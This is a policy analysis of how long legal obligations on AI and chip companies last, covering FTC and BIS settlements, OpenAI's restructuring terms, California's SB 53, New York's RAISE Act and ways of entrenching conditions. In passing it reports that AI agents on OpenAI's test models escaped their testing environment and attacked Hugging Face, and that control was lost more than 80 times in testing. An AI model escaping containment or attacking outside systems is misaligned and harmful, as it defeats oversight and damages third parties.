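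One recent federal judgment does bear on AI. In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta ruled on remedies in the government's case against Google's search monopoly. He barred exclusive distribution contracts for Google's Gemini app as well as its search engine, set a six-year term and provided for a technical committee to help oversee compliance. Google contested the case and later appealed, so the judgment is not a consent decree, but Rule 60(b)(5) applies to it in the same way. The judgment is meant to promote competition and does not set requirements for how Google secures or tests its models.

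### How the FTC set aside its order against Rytr

FTC consent orders usually last 20 years. Under section 5(b) of the FTC Act, the Commission can change or cancel one if the facts or the law have changed, or "if the public interest so requires". The public interest ground makes these orders much easier to end than court decrees. In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the Commission relied on a 1967 appeals court ruling that it needs no stronger public interest to reopen an order than to issue one.

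The order concerned Rytr, a small company whose AI writing assistant had more than 40 uses, including writing customer reviews. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* summarises the case, which the FTC brought in September 2024. Some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews, and the Commission argued that the review tool's "likely only use" was to help people deceive customers with fake ones. Rytr settled, and on December 16, 2024, the Commission's outgoing Democratic majority approved an order banning the company from selling any service for writing reviews or testimonials. Two Republican commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented.

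Ferguson became chairman the next month. In July 2025 Trump's AI Action Plan told the FTC to review all its final orders, consent decrees and injunctions, and to seek changes to any that "unduly burden AI innovation". On December 22 the FTC set the Rytr order aside, which Inside Privacy describes as the agency's first action under the plan. The vote was 2–0, as the FTC had only two members instead of the usual five. The order had lasted 371 days, or about 5% of a 20-year term.

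The two commissioners said that the 2024 complaint had never described a violation of the law. The FTC can pursue a company for giving others the means to deceive, and they wrote that it and the courts had accepted such cases in at least three situations:

- The company supplies deceptive marketing material.
- Its product is deceptive by nature.
- It knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use the product to break the law.

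In their view, none applied because the complaint did not allege that anyone had published a fake review written with Rytr. They also rejected the claim that the service was unfair to consumers, because the complaint lacked evidence of substantial injury and the tool could save honest reviewers time. Ferguson had argued in his dissent that the same theory would also apply to makers of pencils, printers and billboards.

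Ferguson's legal argument is fairly strong. A subscriber who generates tens of thousands of reviews is very unlikely to have bought that many products, but the Commission could have investigated what happened to the reviews. The procedure is more troubling, because the Commission identified no change in Rytr's service or in the FTC Act. Its membership had changed, and, as Reed Smith notes, the new decision largely repeats the 2024 dissent. Companies often settle before a court has tested the complaint, so a later majority can nearly always find weaknesses in it.

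Rytr was also the only party with a right to respond, and it consented. Shoppers who might read fake reviews had no such right. If the FTC wanted to end an order or make it stricter without the company's consent, it would have to explain the proposed change and give the company 30 days to respond.

According to Hogan Lovells, the FTC has reopened orders on its own initiative only a handful of times in 25 years, nearly always to modify them. The FTC also kept some AI cases, and cited its January 2025 order against DoNotPay, which had advertised an AI "robot lawyer", as an example of proper enforcement. To end a federal court's injunction under the same plan, the FTC would have to persuade the judge.

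An FTC regulation forbids fake reviews, so Rytr may not write them itself. The Commission sent warning letters under that rule to ten companies on the day it released Rytr from its consent order. But it can no longer penalise Rytr simply for offering the review tool.

### How BIS used a suspended ban against ZTE

BIS settlements often include a suspended denial order, which would bar the company from taking part in any export transaction subject to the EAR, including receiving American goods. BIS suspends the order for a probationary period, and the order expires if the company meets the settlement's terms. If the company breaks the terms, BIS can activate the order without suing.

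ZTE, a large Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, accepted such a settlement in March 2017. It admitted 380 violations of American export rules, including a conspiracy to evade the embargo on Iran, illegal shipments to North Korea and 96 for obstructing the investigation. ZTE had formed a team of employees to destroy evidence and threatened them with penalties of about $150,000 if they talked. The civil and criminal penalties totaled $1.19 billion, of which BIS suspended $300 million. BIS also suspended a seven-year ban and required six audits.

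BIS's *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation* explains how the arrangement failed. In two letters, ZTE told the government that it had disciplined, or would discipline, 39 employees and officials involved in the violations. When BIS asked for details in February 2018, ZTE admitted that it had not sent the promised letters of reprimand and that all but one of the employees in question had received their 2016 bonuses. BIS gave notice on March 13. ZTE replied three days later, asking why it would risk a ban that "would effectively destroy the Company" over letters and bonuses. BIS answered that ZTE had taken irrational risks before, and activated the full ban on April 15.

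The ban stopped ZTE's main operations within weeks because the company depended on American chips and software. On May 13 Trump wrote on Twitter that he was working with President Xi Jinping to get ZTE back into business and had instructed the Commerce Department to get it done. ZTE signed a replacement deal in June, and BIS lifted the ban on July 13, after 89 days.

BIS's *Superseding Settlement Agreement* required ZTE, in exchange for its release, to pay another $1 billion and put $400 million in escrow, which BIS could claim if ZTE broke the terms. ZTE also had to replace its entire board within 30 days, dismiss every executive at or above senior vice president, and give up its right to challenge the agreement in court. BIS imposed a new ten-year ban but suspended it, and the ban would start on the day BIS determined that ZTE had broken the terms.

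The deal also addressed a problem that had undermined the supercomputer checks of the 1990s. ZTE agreed to let American officials verify how its Chinese customers used controlled goods, outside the two governments' usual understanding on such visits. The Chinese government could still have obstructed an inspector, but ZTE would then have had trouble showing that it was meeting the deal's terms.

### What ZTE's monitor could do

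The agreement required ZTE to pay for an independent "special compliance coordinator" for ten years. BIS chose the coordinator, and only BIS could approve a removal. The coordinator reported equally to BIS and to ZTE's chief executive and board. The parties expected the job to need at least six staff. ZTE had to give the coordinator and staff access to its records, systems and facilities, and could not hire any of them until five years after the order ended. The hiring ban matters because a monitor who hopes for a job at the company has a reason to be lenient.

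A monitor can still miss violations. ZTE's 2017 guilty plea already provided for a three-year independent monitor, and BIS had received the first audit report in January 2018, two months before ZTE admitted its false statements. The new coordinator had more staff and a longer term, but still relied partly on ZTE for honest records. In October 2018 the judge in the criminal case extended the first monitor's term by two years because of the false statements. For a time, ZTE therefore had one monitor answering to a court and another to BIS.

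The coordinator's powers would suit an AI data centre. An ordinary licence might oblige the hypothetical operator to report every quarter, but BIS would rely largely on the operator's own account. A monitor based at the data centre could compare the report with the machines' logs. The settlement also covered resale. ZTE agreed that its obligations would bind anyone who bought the company or substantially all of its business, and it had to write them into the sale contract even if it sold only a division that handled controlled goods.

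### Why the ZTE settlement has lasted

ZTE's settlement with BIS put the company on probation for ten years, until June 2028. When ZTE signed it, the EAR still depended on emergency powers. Two months later Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act, whose savings clause kept existing orders in force. The settlement therefore outlasted its original legal basis.

It also survived two changes of president. In December 2025, Reuters' *China's ZTE may pay more than $1 billion to the US* (2025) reported that ZTE might pay more than $1 billion to settle unrelated claims of foreign bribery. Modern Diplomacy's *China’s ZTE Could Face Over $1 Billion U.S. Penalty* (2025) added that Commerce could reinstate the export ban if it found that ZTE had violated the 2018 agreement. Bribery would not automatically violate the agreement, because the probation terms mainly concern export law and ZTE's earlier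 criminal and sanctions settlements.

Loosening export controls would not by itself release ZTE from its settlement. The audits and the coordinator do not depend on whether ZTE needs a licence for a particular chip, and the suspended ban covers even American goods that anyone else can buy without a licence. ZTE and BIS could still agree to end the settlement early without a judge's approval.

The ban's severity can also weaken it as a deterrent, because a company that expects the president to rescue it has less to fear. The 2018 reversal showed that a president could step in when a ban threatened many jobs and a trade negotiation. The $400 million in escrow gives BIS a smaller penalty it could impose without closing the company, which may make the threat more believable.

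### The Applied Materials settlement

BIS used a lighter version in the chip industry in February 2026. Applied Materials, an American maker of chip manufacturing equipment, had shipped ion implanters, which embed atoms in silicon wafers, to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC without the required licences. According to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials over Alleged Unauthorized Reexports* (2026), the company began building the machines in the United States, finished them in South Korea and treated them as foreign products. BIS disagreed and alleged 56 illegal shipments or attempted shipments between November 2020 and July 2022.

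Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million, which is twice the value of the goods and the most the statute allows, according to BIS (2026). It must also complete two internal audits of its trade in chip equipment with China, due in July 2027 and July 2028 according to Corporate Compliance Insights. BIS suspended a three-year ban on the company's export privileges but can activate the ban if the company misses a payment or an audit deadline. The ban would be a severe penalty because the company sells most of its machines abroad.

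Applied Materials has no equivalent of ZTE's coordinator, and its probation is less than a third as long. The difference is reasonable because Applied Materials, unlike ZTE, had not spent years lying to investigators or destroying evidence. But its internal audits give BIS less independent information than a coordinator would. The probation and the suspended ban will expire in February 2029, a few weeks after the next president takes office.

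### The safety terms in OpenAI's restructuring

The most detailed safety terms in these settlements come from two states, Delaware and California. OpenAI began as a Delaware nonprofit operating in California, and in 2024 it planned to free its business from the nonprofit's control. The attorneys general of both states supervise charities, and either could have gone to court to try to block the plan. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity". OpenAI therefore needed the cooperation of both attorneys general, so they could ask for conditions.

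OpenAI revised the plan so that the nonprofit would control a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the commitments that Attorney General Kathy Jennings obtained on October 28, 2025. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can require changes to a model or halt its release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings and see its safety information.

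California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, secured similar terms in a signed contract, the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). It requires the nonprofit and the company to make a contract giving the safety committee an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security. The nonprofit's representatives must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior company staff must be available to meet it every quarter.

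Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had opposed OpenAI's first plan, welcomed the terms on the company's mission as "a critical foundational requirement". But Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's board did dismiss Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in November 2023, but he returned within days after staff and investors objected. That episode mostly supports Weissman, since the board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not make its decision last.

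A year later, *OpenAI Report Card*, written by anonymous critics, found that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. The memorandum required that within a year a second director, besides the safety committee's chair, serve only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on September 9, 2026, several weeks before the deadline. That gave the nonprofit two such directors out of 11. The other nine also sit on the company's board and owe duties to a business whose investors want a return.

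### How long the OpenAI terms last

The California memorandum has no expiry date and ends only if both parties consent in writing. OpenAI therefore cannot end it alone, and a new attorney general would inherit the contract. But if that attorney general and OpenAI both wanted to end it, they could do so without a judge's approval.

Some terms could lapse while the memorandum remained in force. The nonprofit's rights to appoint the company's directors and to approve a change to the company's mission last only "so long as" it holds a special class of shares, Class N. The nonprofit's board decides whether to give up those shares, and most of its members are also directors of the company. The safety committee's powers do not depend on the shares, but OpenAI can change those powers after notifying the attorney general.

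The nonprofit must give Bonta 21 days' written notice before agreeing to a change of control or mission, or to a reduction in the rights of its Class N shares. Giving up the shares would probably count as a change of control. The notice gives Bonta time to go to court, but not a veto. He can hire experts to examine the proposal at the nonprofit's expense, but the memorandum does not provide for a permanent monitor like ZTE's.

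Disputes over the memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The memorandum sets no fine for a breach, so Bonta's most likely remedy would be an order telling OpenAI to comply. The terms Delaware announced include no end date or penalty, and Jennings might have to rely on her general powers over nonprofits to enforce them. Members of the public are not parties to either arrangement and would struggle to enforce it themselves.

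### What the states did after the Hugging Face attack

The first serious test of the terms came in July 2026, when agents running on OpenAI's experimental models attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days. It alleges that OpenAI had missed or ignored signs that the agents had escaped its testing environment, and that OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

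The safety committee's best-known power is to halt a release, which would not have prevented the Hugging Face hack because OpenAI was still testing the models. But the committee also oversees safety during development, so both states had reason to ask what it knew. Baker (2026) reported in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* that Delaware served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI.

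Bonta sued in November 2026, accusing OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims and endangering the public, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). He brought the case under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which would apply to OpenAI even if it had never signed the memorandum. Using the unfair competition law makes sense because it allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, while the memorandum sets none. The memorandum also preserved both sides' rights in other litigation, so OpenAI cannot use it as a defense.

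The lawsuit could eventually bind OpenAI more firmly than the memorandum does. If Bonta wins an injunction, or OpenAI settles by agreeing to a court judgment, a judge could punish breaches as contempt of court. OpenAI and a future attorney general would then need the court's approval to drop the safety duties.

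## Do duties in standing law last longer?

California's unfair competition and nuisance laws apply to every business in the state, so Attorney General Rob Bonta did not need OpenAI's agreement to sue it. California and New York have also passed statutes for developers of the most advanced AI models. These apply to any developer that trains a large enough model, whether or not it accepts a licence or contract. A state attorney general can decline to enforce these laws, but can't cancel them by agreement, as the parties to a settlement can cancel its terms. Removing them takes a new state law, a court ruling or an act of Congress that overrides state law.

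### What California requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The law firm Goodwin (2025) calls it the first law in the country on the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. A year earlier, Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047.

SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's 2023 order. Most of its duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue also exceeded $500 million in the previous year. These companies must assess catastrophic risks and publish transparency reports and a framework for managing those risks, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*.

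Developers must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. ZwillGen, another law firm, describes these as model behaviour that causes or materially risks death, serious injury or loss of control over the system. The California Legislature's official digest adds that large developers send the same office confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. A rule that applied only when a company released a model would not have covered those risks. For example, the models that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing.

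Under SB 53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation. According to a California Legislature analysis written before Newsom signed the bill, violations include a developer's failure to follow its own framework. The law therefore gives legal force to promises that would otherwise be voluntary. But the developer still writes the framework, so it can make compliance easy by promising little.

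The law also covers fewer companies than its threshold suggests. Suppose the hypothetical operator with 20,000 H100s spends five months training a model past 10^26 operations. It must follow SB 53's whistleblower protections, which bind all frontier developers, but with revenue of $400 million it does not have to publish a framework. If it only rents out its chips, the customer training the model is the developer. SB 53's main duties do not require data centres to screen customers or report who rents large amounts of computing, which the 2025 export rule would have required of some operators abroad.

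### How New York weakened its law before it began

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025, after legislators had agreed to amend it in the new year. She signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert. According to the New York State Senate's text, the amendment repealed the entire original article and replaced it with a new one.

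The first version of the RAISE Act covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains. The final version uses California's definitions instead. It also cuts the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely*. A first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the threshold for counting as large, the maximum for a first violation fell from 2% of revenue to 0.2%.

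New York kept or added some terms of its own. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The developer must also file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026) gives the penalty for not filing as $1,000 a day. The office will publish a list of the developers that have filed. It can also write regulations, so it could tighten some duties without waiting for the legislature, and a later head of the office could loosen them the same way.

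| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Extra test for large developers | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks, report incidents | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents, file a disclosure statement |
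| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general, and the new state office for disclosure statements |

Both states gave up their stricter terms before any duty took effect, perhaps partly because the terms were in statutes. Companies expect a statute to last longer than a licence condition, so they have more reason to fight it. BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule's 19 paragraphs of detailed security terms, whereas large developers have owed SB 53's looser duties since January 2026. But two states are too few to show that durable laws are usually weaker, and Newsom and Hochul may have had other reasons for wanting milder laws.

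### Enforcement in California so far

In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by breaking its own safety commitments when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI said it was confident it complied with the law. Fortune wrote that the company could face millions of dollars in fines, but the maximum is $1 million per violation, so fines that large would require several violations.

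The state's largest case came after the Hugging Face attack. Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI on September 29. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced that his office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. Bonta sued seven weeks after serving the subpoena.

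The California Department of Justice alleges in its complaint that OpenAI admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing but would not give the state full details. It also alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Some of the 80 cases might count as critical safety incidents under SB 53, depending on what happened and when. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, so the public cannot check whether OpenAI filed any. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised annual totals, which may show how many reports developers file but not who filed them.

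Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Such an order could cost the company far more than a few penalties under SB 53. OpenAI's spokesperson said the lawsuit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. That complaint may be fair, but it also suggests that other developers need the same safeguards. Unlike SB 53, which binds every large developer, an injunction would bind only OpenAI.

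### How Washington has tried to displace state laws

Congress can override state law, which lawyers call preemption. In November 2025 Republican lawmakers were again seeking support for language that would block states from enforcing their AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). On December 11 Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws. It tells federal agencies to challenge those that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*). Hochul still signed the RAISE Act later that month.

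An executive order cannot repeal a state law. A federal agency that objects to SB 53 has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, and the second is hard to argue without a federal AI statute. The campaign against state laws also depends on an executive order that a later president could revoke in a day, as Trump revoked Biden's. But if an agency won a case before then, revoking the order would not undo the judgment.

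Companies can bring such cases themselves. On December 29, 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued Bonta over a different California law, which requires developers of generative AI to disclose their training data. xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). A developer could make the same argument against SB 53, but it would probably be weaker. SB 53 makes companies publish their safety procedures, which reveal less to a rival than a list of datasets would, and it keeps the more sensitive reports confidential.

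In June 2026 two members of the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed a draft bill that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks under federal law. In exchange, states could not write or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

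Under a law like that, SB 53 would not be repealed, but California could not enforce most of it for three years. The effect would resemble Commerce's treatment of the Diffusion Rule, except that Congress would have chosen it and replaced some of the duties. After the three years, California could resume enforcement unless Congress extended the ban, as it has done with the Defense Production Act dozens of times. The ban on "enforcing" could also stop cases over violations from before it began, unless the law included a savings clause for them.

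Bonta's case against OpenAI would have a better chance of surviving. Unfair competition and nuisance laws apply equally to a car dealer or a factory, so they do not target AI development. OpenAI could answer that the state was using them to regulate how it trains and tests models, and a court would have to decide whether the ban covered only the laws themselves or also the way Bonta was using them. The RAISE Act adds no obstacle to claims under older laws. Its duties are "cumulative" with those in other laws, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026).

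### What the November 2026 elections changed

Congress had passed no general law on advanced AI by the midterm elections. At the end of September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the vote was a relatively weak one on AI's effect on electricity bills. Bills to control chips more tightly, such as the AI Overwatch Act, had not become law either, and any still pending in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

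Democrats will then control both houses, and Trump will still hold the veto. Many members want strict AI rules, but any bill must get past an administration that prefers light regulation, as Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*. Londono sees this as an opportunity for a modest law. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the elections to leave the patchwork of state laws in place, though they think a federal standard could follow.

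This deadlock helps protect the state laws. Republicans would need Democratic votes in both houses to block SB 53 through Congress, and Democrats are unlikely to supply them without strong federal duties in return. If Trump vetoed the bill because those duties were too strong, Congress would need two-thirds of each house to override him. A compromise like Obernolte and Trahan's could still pass, because it offers something to both sides. If no compromise passes, the main federal threat to SB 53 and the RAISE Act before January 2029 will probably come from the courts.

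### What older statutes suggest

SB 53 has been in force for eleven months and the RAISE Act has not taken effect, so neither has shown that it can last. Both have faced hostile federal officials, but not yet a hostile governor or legislature in their own states. The case for relying on them rests on how hard they are to repeal and on what happened to older statutes.

Some older duties have lasted for decades. Federal contractors have owed duties to disabled workers since 1973, and Congress's 1997 requirements for supercomputer exports are still law. Such examples are easier to find than duties Congress repealed, partly because they are still in force. Even these duties lost much of their effect without Congress repealing them. The Labor Department paused its disability audits in 2025, and presidents raised the speed threshold for checking computer exports until ordinary machines fell below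 it.

An old statute can also seem like a quick way to create a new duty. An agency that wants security rules but cannot get a bill through Congress may decide that an existing law already requires them. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and internet companies, did this in January 2025, but a new majority of commissioners reversed the decision ten months later.

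### The security duty that the FCC read into a wiretapping law

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 requires telephone companies to build their networks so that police with a court order can listen to calls. To prevent abuse of that access, section 105 requires each company to ensure that nobody can start an interception "within its switching premises" without both lawful authority and the involvement of one of its employees.

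On January 16, 2025, four days before Biden left office, the FCC issued a declaratory ruling, a formal statement of what a law means. According to GAO's *Federal Communications Commission* (2026), the FCC concluded that section 105 obliged companies to protect their networks from all unauthorised interception, including by outsiders. It found that a company was unlikely to meet that duty without basic precautions such as changing default passwords, requiring more than one proof of identity at login and fixing known software flaws. Companies had to take these precautions across the whole business, not only where they switched calls.

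In February, three industry groups asked the FCC to reconsider the ruling. On November 21 the commission, now with a different majority, withdrew it. The commission said that section 105 was a narrow duty about switching premises, and that its predecessor had turned it into a security mandate for entire networks. It also said that "interception" means capturing a message in transit, which does not include breaking in to read stored data. The new majority preferred voluntary cooperation with companies, and targeted rules where it had clear authority.

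The legal objection is fairly strong, because Congress wrote "within its switching premises", and it is hard to read those words as covering every computer in the company. The earlier commission argued on practical grounds that an intruder who takes over the wider network may be able to reach the switches from there. But that is a better argument for protecting the routes to the switches than for a rule covering the whole business.

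The FCC also said that the previous commission should have invited public comment before imposing such broad requirements. The January document proposed ordinary regulations but put the new reading of section 105 into force without waiting for them. That saved time, but it also made the duty easier to remove, because removing a finished regulation would normally have taken another rulemaking.

Senator Maria Cantwell asked GAO in January 2026 whether the FCC should have sent the reversal to Congress. The FCC argued that both rulings were adjudications, which settle how the law applies to particular parties, and that it had only restored the previous position. GAO disagreed on July 29, relying on *City of Arlington v. FCC* (2012), in which a federal appeals court looked at what an FCC ruling did rather than what the commission called it. A decision on one company's request for a waiver is an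 adjudication, whereas a requirement for every company in the industry resembles a rule. The FCC had weakened its position by saying that the original January ruling should have been made through a rulemaking, because withdrawing a rule is normally a rule too.

GAO cited its decision from two months earlier on the Diffusion Rule, and the practical result is similar. The reversal should not have taken effect before the FCC reported it to Congress, but GAO cannot make the FCC enforce the January ruling. GAO's reasoning also does little to support that ruling. GAO found that the January ruling had itself "functioned as a rule", though it did not decide whether the first FCC majority should also have reported to Congress.

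Section 105 is still law, and so is the FCC's duty to write regulations under it. Telephone companies must still prevent unauthorised wiretaps at their switches, supervise the staff who can start a wiretap and keep a record of each wiretap. The wider duties on passwords and software flaws lasted 309 days because they depended on the commission's reading of the statute. A future FCC majority could read section 105 broadly again, but companies would have good reason to wait for a regulation, or for Congress to amend the statute, before spending much money to comply.

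## Can a condition be written to outlast its hook, and should it?

A drafter who expects a condition's legal basis to be removed, as the FCC's reading of the wiretapping law was, can also tie the duty to something else, such as a contract, a deposit or the chip itself. These measures protect a condition from only some of the ways it can end, and the strongest also make it harder for voters to change the policy.

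### Survival clauses

A survival clause is a contract term that keeps certain duties in force after the rest of the contract, or the reason for signing it, has ended. Companies routinely use one to protect confidential information. A statutory savings clause had a similar effect when it kept Defense Production Act contracts in force during the 2025 lapse. A survival clause for a data centre could require the operator to guard model weights for five years, whether or not its chips still need an export licence.

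The clause has to be in a document that lasts. An executive order won't work, because a later president who revokes the order also revokes the clause. A licence is little better, because BIS's own regulations end licence conditions when BIS removes the control, and a licensing officer cannot overrule a regulation. The duty therefore needs a separate agreement. BIS can plainly sign one to settle a violation, but its authority to demand one from an exporter that has done nothing wrong is much less clear.

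The drafter should also attach the text of the security standard, to avoid the kind of argument there has been over which version of the rules OpenAI's Pentagon contract refers to. Even then, the clause preserves only the duty, which someone must still be willing to enforce.

### Duties that follow the chips

A contract normally binds only the people who sign it, but an easement, which is a right over land, also binds the land's later owners. Serkin's *Entrenching Environmentalism* examines a town that gave a charity conservation easements over the town's own land, so a later council could not simply decide to build there. The easements had nearly the same effect as a zoning rule that nobody could repeal, which the town had no power to pass.

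Chips have no real equivalent. In *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017), the Supreme Court held that a printer company gave up its patent rights in an ink cartridge when it sold the cartridge, even if the buyer had agreed to limits on reuse. The company could still sue that buyer for breach of contract, but not someone who acquired the cartridge later.

A drafter can instead require each seller to get the next buyer to sign the condition, as ZTE's settlement did for sales of its business. If one seller fails to do this, later buyers aren't bound. Leasing the chips is safer because the supplier still owns them and can demand them back, though it has to finance them. A regulation that binds whoever holds the chips, like the November 2026 rule on remote access, avoids the problem but lasts only until BIS repeals it.

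### A second party that can sue

A duty that only one government can enforce is worth little once that government loses interest. The agreement can also give a state, a customer or a charity the right to enforce it. Connecticut used its lenders this way in 2017, when the legislature put limits on spending and borrowing into the state's promises to bondholders. One senator said this would "bind future Legislatures", according to CT Mirror. He added that the governor and three-fifths of the legislature could suspend at least one of the limits in extreme circumstances.

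In a data centre, the obvious second party is the AI developer whose weights are on the machines, because it would lose the most if somebody stole the weights. Under ordinary American contract law, the people who signed a contract can usually cancel an outsider's rights until the outsider accepts or relies on them. The agreement should therefore say that the developer must consent to any change.

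This works less well for the quarterly report to the government on who rents computing power, because customers gain nothing from it and some would rather it stopped.

### Money held back

A deposit makes a breach expensive without a lawsuit. The operator deposits money with a bank, which releases it to the government if a stated event occurs, such as a missed report. Under a 1977 federal law, coal companies must provide a bond before they mine, and they recover the last of it only after the restored land has kept its plants for at least five years. If the company goes bankrupt, its promise to restore the land might be worth nothing, but the bond is still available.

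American courts will enforce an agreed payment for breach of contract only if it is a reasonable estimate of the harm, which is hard to calculate when the breach is a missing report. The government can also give up its right to the money. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 lets the Commerce Department recover a chipmaker's subsidy if the company substantially expands advanced production in China within ten years. But when the government took a stake of about 10% in Intel in August 2025, Intel announced that the deal would remove the clawback and profit-sharing terms on $2.2 billion of grants it had already received.

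### Investment-review agreements and golden shares

Foreign companies that want to buy American businesses often sign national security agreements with the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, for which Connor Martin used to negotiate. T-Mobile, which has a German parent, signed one in 2018 to win clearance for its merger with Sprint. In 2024 the committee announced a $60 million penalty against T-Mobile for failing to prevent and promptly report unauthorised access to sensitive data. Biden's administration was thus enforcing an agreement made under Trump's. These agreements last partly because the buyer can't easily return what it received. Unwinding a merger breaks up a working company, whereas refusing an exporter its next licence stops future sales.

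When Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel, the U.S. government received a "golden share", which gives its holder special powers over a company. *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement* (Friedman, McAllister and colleagues, 2025) explains that Trump made a security agreement the condition for lifting a ban on the merger. Under that agreement, U.S. Steel issued the government a single share that pays nothing and cannot be sold, according to the law firm Cravath. Holland and Alper reported that the companies need the president's consent to cut or delay $14 billion of promised investment, move production or jobs abroad, or close plants before certain dates.

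The Daily Upside's *US Flexes Golden Share in Nippon Merger with US Steel* reports that Nippon wanted these powers to end after three or four years, but American officials insisted on keeping them permanently. The drafters also planned for a change of president. Trump controls the share while he is in office, and the Treasury and Commerce departments control it under any other president, according to AP's *Trump gets ‘golden share’ power in US Steel buyout*. In a November 2025 letter, Trump (2025) gave a Commerce under secretary a role in overseeing the agreement.

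A golden share in an AI company could require the company to get the government's consent before weakening its security programme. The share would survive the repeal of every chip rule because it is part of the company's ownership. But whoever holds it can consent to anything without a judge's approval or public notice. Officials could also use it for purposes unrelated to security, which is a good reason to define its powers narrowly. Such shares are rare in the United States, as S&P Global notes, so there is little American evidence of how successive administrations treat them. The investment committee has no say over the hypothetical operator unless a foreign investor takes a stake in it.

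### Limits built into the chip

Researchers have proposed putting some of the checking into the hardware. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe how a chip could prove where it is. A server in a known place sends it a challenge, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key that no other chip has. The server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds suggests a maximum distance of:

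200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

Several servers together can narrow this down. An owner could defeat the check by putting the key in a different chip, so the design depends on preventing the owner from extracting it.

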